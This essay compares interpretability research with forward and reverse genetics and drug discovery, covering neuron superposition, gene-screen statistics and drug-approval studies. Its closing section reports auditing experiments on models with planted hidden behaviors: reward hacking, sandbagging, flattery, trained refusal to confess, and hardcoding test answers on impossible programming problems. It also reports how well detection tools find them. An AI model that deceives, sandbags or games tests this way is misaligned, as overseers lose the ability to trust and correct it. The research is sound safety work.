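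Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to use what researchers learn from it to build the next one. He also suggests linking a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow range of text. So far the approach has explained only models built to be interpretable, but Gao guesses that it will extend to ordinary models.

Weight decomposition, which he also considers promising, works on an existing network. An SAE describes the activity that a network produces, while weight decomposition tries to find parts in the weights that produce it. A layer's weights form a table of numbers *W*, and researchers look for simple pieces that add up to it:

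*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *uₙvₙ*ᵀ

Each piece measures how strongly the input points along *v* and adds that amount of *u* to the output. Many sets of pieces add up to the same table, so the researchers prefer a set in which, for any given input, switching off all but a few pieces barely changes what the network does. If this works, the pieces are candidates for the network's own mechanisms. Someone still has to go through a long list of pieces and work out what each one is for.

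### Cammarata's case against superposition

Most of these methods grew out of the belief that ordinary neurons are unreadable. Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the curve detectors in InceptionV1, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was largely a mistake. He called the essay a working hypothesis, and in it he criticized evidence he had helped produce.

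In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. A car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. If so, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now says that none of them does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. He found that it responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

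He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original network, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is probably his best evidence, because if networks turned to superposition when they ran short of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things. The evidence comes from image networks, however, and language models have far more facts to store.

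For language models, Cammarata relies on inspecting individual neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a "pole" because the two can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

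He thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call these uses unrelated.

The 90% therefore depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. It also depends on how many weak activations the researchers include. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activity predicted that the word "boat" would come next. Cammarata gave a single figure partly because early readers wanted one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

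### Testing the neurons

Other researchers had already found signs that neurons were better units than the field assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons could be as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

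The main technical test of Cammarata's claims came in November from his employer, the startup Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few groups for each token (a word or word fragment). When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations at each step, the model's loss, the error in its predictions, rose by only 2.9%.

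That result shows that few neurons matter at any moment, but not what they mean. Features in superposition would also be active rarely. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped similar uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

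AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since almost any description that mentions Colorado would separate text about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, similar to Gao's measure of feature quality, the team switched off a neuron and had a model simulate its strong activations from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. These are good results for single neurons, but small errors might add up if researchers replaced many neurons with simulations at once.

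Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer support from outside Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they worked on through Anthropic's fellows program. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it is active in text about password cracking and in text about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron still appears in two unrelated facts, so whether it has one function or two depends on whether a researcher looks at its inputs or its output.

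### The case against "already clean"

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed challenge so far. Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, so this study repeated the measurement on 23 open models from several families. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token if the loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

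The model that Goodfire tested also looked less sparse when the count included the shared expert in its layers, which is always on and which Goodfire had left out. By that count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if researchers rank all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from how the router sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, where the router seems to depend less on what the token is.

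The study's title overstates its evidence. A model could use 286,000 neurons for one token and each could still have a clear function, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's 90% figure. The study does show that understanding each neuron would not make the model easy to understand, because a researcher explaining a single token from the largest Gemma 3 would have to start with 286,000 descriptions.

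According to *Media Monitor*, several researchers made broader criticisms to *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

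Potts's remark came before Goodfire published its measurements, which turn at least part of the hunch into testable claims. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Because money is at stake, independent tests would be more convincing than further results from Goodfire.

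### Choosing a parts list

There may be no single right unit. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides could be right about different parts of a transformer. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors expects features to overlap there, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among the neurons, where she thinks interference would do too much harm. As further evidence, she cites VPD, a weight decomposition method that found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

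A network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role in the computation. It does nothing similar to the individual numbers in the residual stream, so there is a mathematical reason to treat the two differently. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) nevertheless finds that some of those numbers respond in similar ways across independently trained models, though the effect is weak. The paper also notes that a neuron with a special role can still have more than one meaning.

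Neurons are practical to work with because everyone who studies a model starts with the same list. Learned dictionaries are less stable. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what an MLP layer computes. In late layers, many of their features were close copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs, so two teams could decompose the same layer into different features. But transcoders were better than neurons at picking out fine-grained concepts, which suggests that a list of neurons leaves out something the model uses.

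In reverse genetics, a researcher can choose a sequenced gene and tell another laboratory exactly which one to disable. Component-first interpretability researchers have several possible lists of parts and no agreement on which to use. This makes it hard even to say how much of a model they understand. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with a recognizable main job, while Hilton's 0.01% is a share of everything that goes on inside a leading model, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Researchers can make progress with Gao's sparse models without settling the question, because the circuits are small enough to check directly. But a team that wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism in an ordinary model has to know what would count as having checked every part, and a complete list of neurons would not be enough if the mechanism lay in a combination of them.

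## What forward and reverse genetics each found, and how fast

Besides an agreed list of parts, geneticists have half a century of published searches in both directions, usually with the number of organisms examined and genes found. These numbers allow a rough comparison, though which direction did better depends a good deal on the measure used.

### Searches that started from a trait

The paralyzed worms in Sydney Brenner's interview came from a search he reported in *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (1974). He treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations and let them reproduce for two generations, so that some descendants inherited the same mutation on both copies of a chromosome. He then picked out by eye any worm that moved or looked abnormal. He isolated 619 mutants and characterized about 300 of them, identifying about 100 genes. Mutations in 77 of these genes changed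 how the worm moved. In one carefully controlled batch, he started 318 plates from single worms and got 69 mutants, or about one for every five plates.

Many of Brenner's mutants had mutations in the same genes. All 21 that twitched had mutations in a single gene, so he was fairly sure that no other gene could produce a twitching worm. He did not think he had found every gene that builds the nervous system, and one of his side experiments shows why. He looked for worms that could tolerate tetramisole, a drug that normally paralyzes them, and found 14 mutants of one resistant type, with mutations in four genes. He already knew three of the genes from worms that moved badly. Worms with mutations in the fourth moved almost normally, so he could hardly have found that gene by watching how worms moved.

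Leland Hartwell's group wanted to find the genes that control cell division in yeast, but a cell that can't divide leaves no descendants to study. The group therefore looked for mutants that divided normally at one temperature and stopped at a higher one. By 1973 it had 148 such mutants in 32 genes. Cells with mutations in the same gene nearly always stopped with the same shape, while mutations in different genes often produced different shapes. The group didn't know what any of the genes' proteins did, but it concluded from the shapes that each gene probably acted at its own step in the cycle.

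In the best-known search of this kind, carried out in Heidelberg in 1979 and 1980, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus tried to find nearly every gene that a fly embryo uses to lay out its body. They fed male flies a mutation-causing chemical and founded thousands of lines, each carrying one treated chromosome. After two generations of inbreeding, a quarter of the embryos in a line inherited two copies of any new mutation. If the embryo needed the gene, that quarter never hatched. The researchers made the dead embryos transparent and examined the cuticle, an outer skin whose belts of tiny hairs mark the segments of the body. Two people looked at each embryo together through a shared microscope because they didn't know what to expect and one tired observer might have missed something, as Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard recall in *The Heidelberg Screen for Pattern Mutants of Drosophila*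 (2016).

Nüsslein-Volhard, Wieschaus and their colleagues screened the large chromosomes separately and published the results in three papers titled *Mutations affecting the pattern of the larval cuticle in Drosophila melanogaster*. Nüsslein-Volhard, Wieschaus and Kluding (1984) covered the second chromosome; Jürgens, Wieschaus and colleagues (1984) covered the third; and Wieschaus, Nüsslein-Volhard and Jürgens covered the X chromosome.

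| | Second chromosome | Third chromosome | X chromosome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines bred | 5,764 | 12,600 | 8,614 | 26,978 |
| Lines in which at least a quarter of eggs failed to hatch | 2,843 | about 7,100 | 1,719 | about 11,700 |
| Mutants with a clear defect in the cuticle | 272 | 198 | 114 | 584 |
| Genes | 61 | 45 | 20 | 126 |

On the second chromosome, 4,217 of the 5,764 lines carried at least one lethal mutation, and on the X chromosome 2,711 of 8,614 did. Few of these mutations were relevant to the search, because most of the affected flies died later in life or died as embryos with a normal cuticle. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard's later account gives a total of 120 genes. That total and the one in the 1984 papers both include 100 genes with several mutants each. They seem to differ in the number of genes known from a single mutant, which is 26 in the 1984 papers and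 20 in the later account.

Either total is surprisingly small. Colleagues had warned that development might involve thousands of genes and that the search would produce more mutants than anyone could analyze. The team found that only about 2.5% of the roughly 5,000 genes then thought necessary for a fly's survival specifically and visibly affected the pattern of the cuticle.

Some of the defects were also ones nobody had predicted. Some embryos lacked parts of every second segment. The researchers found no mutants that lacked one particular segment, though they might have expected some. *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* (1980), their first report, described 15 genes and concluded that the embryo organizes its segments on at least three scales: the whole egg, a unit two segments long, and the single segment. A biologist with only a list of genes would probably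 not have thought to look for a two-segment unit.

Many of the genes turned out to matter beyond flies. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022) explains that the collection included parts of most of the major cell signaling systems, including Hedgehog and Wnt, and that vertebrates use the same systems. The search was driven by curiosity, but it ended up supplying models of human disease.

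The success of the fly screens encouraged two groups to try the same approach in a vertebrate. According to *Small Fish, Big Science*, Nüsslein-Volhard in Tübingen and Wolfgang Driever and Mark Fishman in Boston started large zebrafish screens in 1992–1993, and both groups published their results in a single issue of the journal *Development* in 1996. *The identification of genes with unique and essential functions in the development of the zebrafish, Danio rerio* reports that the Tübingen group identified 4,264 mutants. The group discarded most of those with only general abnormalities and assigned 894 of the rest to 372 genes, an average of 2.4 mutants per gene.

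In an interview, *Zebrafish Functional Genomics* (2000), the geneticist Stefan Schulte-Merker suggested that the screen might have hit about 1,777 genes, which is all 4,264 mutants divided by 2.4 mutants per gene. He warned that nobody could be sure without mapping the mutants or crossing them with one another. His calculation also assumes that the discarded mutants repeated genes as often as those the group kept, so 372 genes is the safer figure.

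The zebrafish work also shows how slowly a forward screen can identify genes. In 2007, eleven years after a journal devoted an issue to the mutants, *Large-scale mapping of mutations affecting zebrafish development* gave rough positions for 319 of the Tübingen genes, 277 of which were still unidentified. Cheap sequencing has since made finding the gene behind a mutant much faster.

### Estimating how many genes a screen missed

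A screen that keeps finding the same genes is probably near saturation, the point at which it has hit nearly every gene it can detect. Geneticists can estimate how close a screen is to saturation from how often they have hit each gene.

Suppose mutations land at random and every gene is equally easy to hit. If the average number of hits per gene is *m*, the number of hits on any one gene follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* hits is

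*P*(*k*) = *mᵏe*⁻*ᵐ*/*k*!

The chance that a gene gets no hits is *e*⁻*ᵐ*. A screen that averages one hit per gene should miss 37% of the genes, one that averages three should miss 5%, and one that averages five should miss less than 1%. With this in mind, the Heidelberg team aimed for about five hits per gene. Its dose of the chemical mutated any given gene in about one sperm in 1,000, so it needed about 5,000 lines.

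*A Genetic Strategy for Probing the Functional Diversity of Magnetosome Formation* applies the formula to bacteria that build tiny internal magnets. The researchers found 26 mutants in 10 genes, an average of 2.6 per gene. Since *e*^(−2.6) is 0.074, they estimated that they had found 92.6% of the genes their method could detect.

This makes the screen look slightly more complete than it was, because the average covers only the genes the researchers found, and genes with no hits would lower it. *The estimation of the number of mutationally silent loci in saturation-mapping experiments* (Barrett, 1980) corrects for this by fitting a Poisson distribution that leaves out the zeros. For the magnetic bacteria, a similar correction lowers *m* to about 2.35 and raises the estimated share of genes missed from 7.4% to about 9.5%.

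A quicker estimate needs only *n*₁, the number of genes with one hit, and *n*₂, the number with two. If there are *N* genes in all, the Poisson distribution gives

*n*₁ = *Nme*⁻*ᵐ* and *n*₂ = *Nm*²*e*⁻*ᵐ*/2

Squaring *n*₁ and dividing by 2*n*₂ cancels every *m* except the one in the exponent, which leaves *Ne*⁻*ᵐ*, the number of genes with no hits:

missed genes ≈ *n*₁²/(2*n*₂)

If 20 genes are hit once and 40 are hit twice, the estimate is 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 missed genes. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many species a survey missed.

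But some genes are easier to hit than others. A long gene offers a mutagen a bigger target, and some proteins keep working after changes that would ruin others. In *Simulation and estimation of gene number in a biological pathway*, a study of mouse cells, a model predicted the number of genes found better when it assumed that longer genes mutate more often than when it assumed equal rates. In *A Genetic Screen for Mutants with Supersized Lipid Droplets in Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers hit four genes more than 15 times each and another four only once each. A few very mutable genes raise the average number of hits per gene and make a screen look more complete than it is. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because researchers would then be choosing which genes to count, as *A Germline Clone Screen on the X Chromosome Reveals Novel Meiotic Mutants* points out.

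Brenner reported how 258 worm mutants were distributed over 77 genes, an average of about 3.4 per gene. The middle column gives the distribution expected if all the genes were equally mutable, after the correction for genes with no mutants.

| Hits on the gene | Genes expected | Genes Brenner found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 21 |
| 3–4 | 32 | 11 |
| 5–8 | 17 | 12 |
| More than 8 | fewer than 1 | 6 |

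The Poisson distribution fits badly. It predicts about 3 missed genes, whereas the formula based on the numbers of genes hit once and twice gives 27²/(2 × 21), or about 17. Even that formula tends to give too low a number when mutability varies, because the genes that are hardest to hit are more likely to be missed. Brenner had probably missed at least a fifth as many genes as he found. He noticed that the distribution was far from random and suspected that he spotted some kinds of mutant more easily than others, but he still called the results "nearly saturated", which seems a little generous. When statisticians reanalyzed eight published screens and allowed mutability to vary, they also found much more uncertainty about the missing genes than geneticists had assumed.

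Searching again in another way gives much more convincing evidence than a formula, since it doesn't assume that genes are equally mutable. Wieschaus and colleagues examined embryos with 63 different deletions, which together removed 74% of the X chromosome. Apart from some defects in the head and in how the cuticle matured, they saw only what their existing mutants would have led them to expect. A later screen of the X chromosome, as large as the original, added only one gene.

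Geneticists can now also sequence their mutants and count the damaged genes directly. *Probability of phenotypically detectable protein damage by ENU-induced mutations* reports such a count for a large program of random mutagenesis in mice. By March 2017 the program had recorded 119,452 mutations likely to matter, and the researchers calculated that 33.7% of mouse genes had both copies damaged in at least one animal. Most genes therefore remained untested, however often the same ones had turned up.

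All these methods estimate only how many genes remain to be found for the trait that the researchers scored. The Heidelberg team examined only the cuticle. In the early 1990s, another laboratory screened 13,000 lines with markers for the nervous system and found several genes that the Heidelberg screen had missed. Flies also receive many proteins and RNAs from their mothers in the egg, so an embryo with two broken copies of a gene can survive until its cuticle has formed normally, and the screen then misses the gene. If a fly needs two working copies of a gene to reach adulthood, a line with one broken copy may die out before anyone can examine its embryos.

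### Surveys that started from a list of genes

Once researchers had sequenced a whole genome, they could work through its genes one at a time, and they did this first in yeast. Giaever and colleagues (2002), in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, deleted 96% of the yeast's recognized genes, each in its own strain. They gave every strain a short DNA "barcode", so they could grow thousands of strains in one flask and then measure the barcodes to see which strains had grown more slowly. About 19% of the genes were essential for growth in a rich medium. Most of the other strains grew well, so the team couldn't tell from that experiment what the missing genes did. They found roles for some of them by growing the strains in harsher conditions, such as with added salt or a different sugar.

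*The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (Hillenmeyer and colleagues, 2008) extended this work to 1,144 tests of the collection under different drugs and stressful conditions. It found that 97% of the deletions slowed growth in at least one test. The exact figure depends on how strict the cutoff for slow growth was, because running so many tests gives every strain more chances to look slow by accident. Still, most of the genes that had seemed dispensable were useful under some condition. A knockout may also show no effect because other genes compensate for the missing one.

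Component-first interpretability researchers face the same problem. If they remove a model's neurons one at a time and test each altered model on ordinary text, they may conclude that most neurons do very little, when they have mainly learned that ordinary text is the wrong test for those neurons.

Kamath and colleagues (2003), in *Systematic functional analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans genome using RNAi*, used a knockdown method called gene silencing on worms, feeding them bacteria engineered to produce RNA that matched one worm gene at a time. They tested 16,757 genes, about 86% of those then predicted, and saw an effect for 1,722, around two-thirds of which had no previously known effect. That was about 17 times the roughly 100 genes Brenner had defined in 1974, and the researchers had each gene's sequence from the start. But silencing works poorly in worm neurons, so such a survey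 can miss genes that Brenner found by watching worms move.

Mice are slower and more expensive to study. *High-throughput discovery of novel developmental phenotypes* (Dickinson et al., 2016) reports on the first 1,751 genes that the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium knocked out. Knocking out 410 of them was lethal. By 2021 the consortium had produced mutant mice for 5,061 genes, about a quarter of the mouse's protein-coding genes, and it has continued since. It takes the same set of measurements on each mutant line, such as weight, blood chemistry and hearing, which makes the genes easy to compare. However, a gene that matters only in situations the consortium doesn't measure will look unimportant.

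Beetles provide a closer comparison between the two directions. In *The iBeetle large-scale RNAi screen reveals gene functions for insect development*, researchers silenced the genes of the red flour beetle and compared the results with those from decades of fly mutants. An estimated 42% of beetle genes and 43% of fly genes had some visible effect when disrupted. But among genes whose loss killed the embryo, 81% produced cuticle defects in the beetle and only 15% in the fly, probably mainly because silencing also removed the mother's contribution, which had protected many fly embryos until after the cuticle formed. The reverse survey therefore revealed defects that the forward screens had missed. It also produced false positives, and the researchers corrected the beetle figures on the assumption that 26% of the apparent effects were false.

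### The minimal genome

The simplest cell built by 2016 is a warning against relying on a list of parts. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison et al., 2016) describes how a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to make a bacterium with almost no genes beyond those it needed to live and grow at a reasonable speed in the laboratory. The team started with a synthetic version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and disrupted its genes to learn which ones it could do without. They then designed smaller genomes, built them chemically and put them into cells to see whether the cells grew.

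The final version had 473 genes. The team had synthesized the whole genome and had direct evidence that the cell needed nearly all of it, but could not assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, almost a third. For some of these, the team had a general idea of the function, for instance that the protein moves something across the membrane, but did not know what it moves.

A complete and correct list of components can therefore leave out most of what a researcher wants to know, even for a cell far simpler than yeast. Interpretability researchers who agreed on a model's components would have finished only this first stage. But biologists did learn from the experiment exactly which genes they didn't understand, which they could not have learned from a forward screen.

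### Comparing the yields

Some of the studies can be put side by side, as long as one remembers that their units differ.

| Study | What researchers examined | What they found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brenner's controlled batch of worms | 318 plates | 69 mutants | 1 in 5 |
| Fly embryo screen | 26,978 lines | 120 genes | 1 in 225 |
| Yeast deletions in rich medium | about 5,900 genes | about 1,100 essential genes | 1 in 5 |
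| Worm gene silencing | 16,757 genes | 1,722 genes with an effect | 1 in 10 |

The fly screen had by far the lowest yield per experiment, but it was looking for something much rarer. Kamath and colleagues counted any effect they could see, including death, whereas the Heidelberg team discarded thousands of lines that carried lethal mutations because the embryos' cuticles looked normal. Repeats also lower the yield of forward screens. The fly team hit the average gene in its collection four or five times, and it needed those repeats to know when to stop. In a reverse survey, researchers need to re-examine a gene only to check the result.

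Yield per gene examined is easy to calculate for a reverse survey, because researchers know which genes they tested. For the fly screen, it must be estimated. The team estimated that its lines carried about 17,200 lethal mutations. Spread over roughly 5,000 genes, that is more than three per gene, so the team had tested most of those genes at least once without knowing which ones. About one in 40 had a role in the pattern. The rate was low because few fly genes have such a role, and starting from a list of genes would not have raised it. Yield per gene also depends partly on how hard researchers look. For the yeast collection, it rose from 19% to 97% between 2002 and 2008 because researchers tried more conditions and accepted slower growth as an effect.

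Useful findings matter most but are the hardest to count. Forward genetics seems to have produced more of them, at least in the early stages of a field. Every gene in the fly collection came with a visible clue about what it did, and the other genes in its class suggested how they worked together. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard, who are hardly neutral, describe their mutants as a major source for research on development throughout the 1980s and 1990s. The Nobel committee agreed and gave them a share of the 1995 prize. Hartwell and Brenner won in 2001 and 2002, also for work that began with mutants. Nobel Prizes for reverse genetics have been mainly for its methods, gene silencing in 2006 and mouse knockouts in 2007. Prizes are a crude measure, and they favor whoever arrives first. Thousands of people may use a survey of all genes as a reference without anyone calling it a discovery.

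The fly screen also had a very good trait to examine, the cuticle, which is easy to see, survives after the embryo dies and shows what happened in many of its cells. Behavior-first researchers can't assume that a model's outputs are equally informative. If many faults lead to the same bad answer, researchers will find plenty of cases and still not know how many causes there are.

### The same contest in drug discovery

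Drug companies have faced a choice much like the one between forward and reverse genetics, with more money at stake. In phenotypic discovery, researchers test compounds on cells or animals and look for a helpful change, such as cancer cells that stop dividing. They may not learn which protein the drug acts on until years later. In target-based discovery, they first choose a protein that seems to cause the disease, then search for a compound that acts on it.

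*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) compares phenotypic screening with target-based work among drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008. It concentrates on the 75 "first-in-class" drugs, the first to work in a new way. Of the 50 that were small molecules, phenotypic screening produced 28 and target-based work 17, although most companies were concentrating on targets at the time. The paper separately counts the other 25, which were biologics, large molecules such as antibodies.

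Three years later, Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann found nearly the opposite in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014). Of the 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013, they attributed 78 to target-based work and only eight to phenotypic screening.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups sorted the drugs. Eder and colleagues counted 33 biologics as target-based, which is reasonable because a company that makes an antibody has to choose what it should bind to. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, target-based discovery would have led in their data too, by 42 drugs to 28. Swinney and Anthony also defined "phenotypic" more broadly than Eder and colleagues, who used the word only when researchers had tested many compounds without assuming a target. Eder and colleagues put most of the other drugs found without a target into a separate "chemocentric" group, where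 chemists had started from a compound whose effects they already knew.

The definitions don't explain everything, because target-based work still leads by 45 drugs to 35 when the later study's biologics are excluded and all the drugs found without a target are combined. The later study also covers five more years, which probably matters because a new drug often takes more than a decade to reach the market. Companies adopted target-based methods on a large scale only in the 1990s, so many of the results were still in development when the first study ended. Someone who judged the new strategy by its first ten years of finished products would have judged it too early. The same caution applies to verdicts on component-first interpretability, including Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that more than a decade of work has returned almost nothing.

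Neither study can show which approach is more likely to succeed, because both count only approved drugs, not failed projects. If companies ran five target-based projects for every phenotypic one, 45 target-based successes against 35 phenotypic ones would mean that a phenotypic project was almost four times as likely to produce a drug. If they ran equal numbers, a target-based project would be somewhat more likely to produce one.

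## What each direction has found when tested on the same AI models

In experiments on AI models, unlike in the drug studies, researchers can count failures as well as successes. They plant a flaw in a model, ask investigators who don't know what it is to look for it, and record every attempt. They can also change the investigators' tools while keeping the model the same.

The investigators in these experiments are usually looking for a behavior, so they all work behavior-first to some extent, and the experiments don't cleanly compare the two research directions. The investigators differ in whether they can look inside the model and in where their tools for doing so come from. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes from component-first research, while most steering directions come from comparing examples of a behavior. If component-first research is useful, its tools should help investigators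 find things they would miss by only questioning the model.

### Auditing games

The hidden goal in the experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. That is a good success rate, but it covers only one goal in one model. Some investigators also learned the goal from the training data, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped.

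Two of the techniques used in that experiment don't involve the model's internals. Investigators can have a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue raw text outside the chat format. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

Questioning has limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an auditing game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators who could only observe the models from outside could not identify the sandbaggers. This makes sense, because deliberate failure can look just like a lack of ability. The result is a reason to want internal tools, but it doesn't show that they work.

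Games with human investigators also produce evidence slowly, since people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent that could start fresh each time.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviors include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favoring a particular country. The team planted each behavior by training on either conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. It then trained the models not to confess, and one of the two methods also penalized confessions directly.

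The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was testing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Attempts that succeeded |
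|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with help | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with help | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with help | No | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

"With help" means that a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and the agent saw all the results. Without this help, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5–35.0%. The agent often used the tools badly, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

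The five internal tools did best on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They averaged 46.9% there, against 40.2% for ordinary chat. They made almost no difference on the models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On the two groups with the stricter training, they did 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. The four groups are the same size, so the average gain over all 56 models is close to zero.

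Much of that poor average comes from honesty steering, which often made models confess to faults they didn't have and led the agent to pursue false leads. The other four internal tools averaged about three points better than chat. The best were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a steering direction derived from prompts that encourage confession. SAEs and the logit lens, which shows what word the model seems to be predicting at a middle layer, helped little on any group.

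This ranking doesn't follow the split between directions, because both the worst internal tool and one of the best came from comparing examples of a behavior. The 896 attempts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 14 behaviors and one underlying model. Activation oracles beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviors, but if the two were equally good, a result at least that favorable would happen by chance about 40% of the time. The outside tools that received help have a much larger lead, but mostly on the models trained on documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

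### What the SAEs found

The best result for SAEs came from a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had an SAE. With the SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of governments, then asked the model about AI policy.

This is the kind of help that component-first researchers hope for, because nobody had told the agent to ask about regulation. But activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 attempts on the same model, and two of the outside tools led to success in 15. The model was also one of 12 that the team had used while developing its tools, so results on it may make the tools look slightly better than they are. Another planted behavior was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find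 it. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

In a third case, the SAE found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. A score on AuditBench therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool.

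SAEs already had a mixed record on practical tasks, and AuditBench does not change that, although it shows that a list of features can occasionally give an investigator a good idea.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

Planted flaws may make internal tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these tools on odd behaviors that models had developed on their own. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function that multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down, and adds a second number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9.

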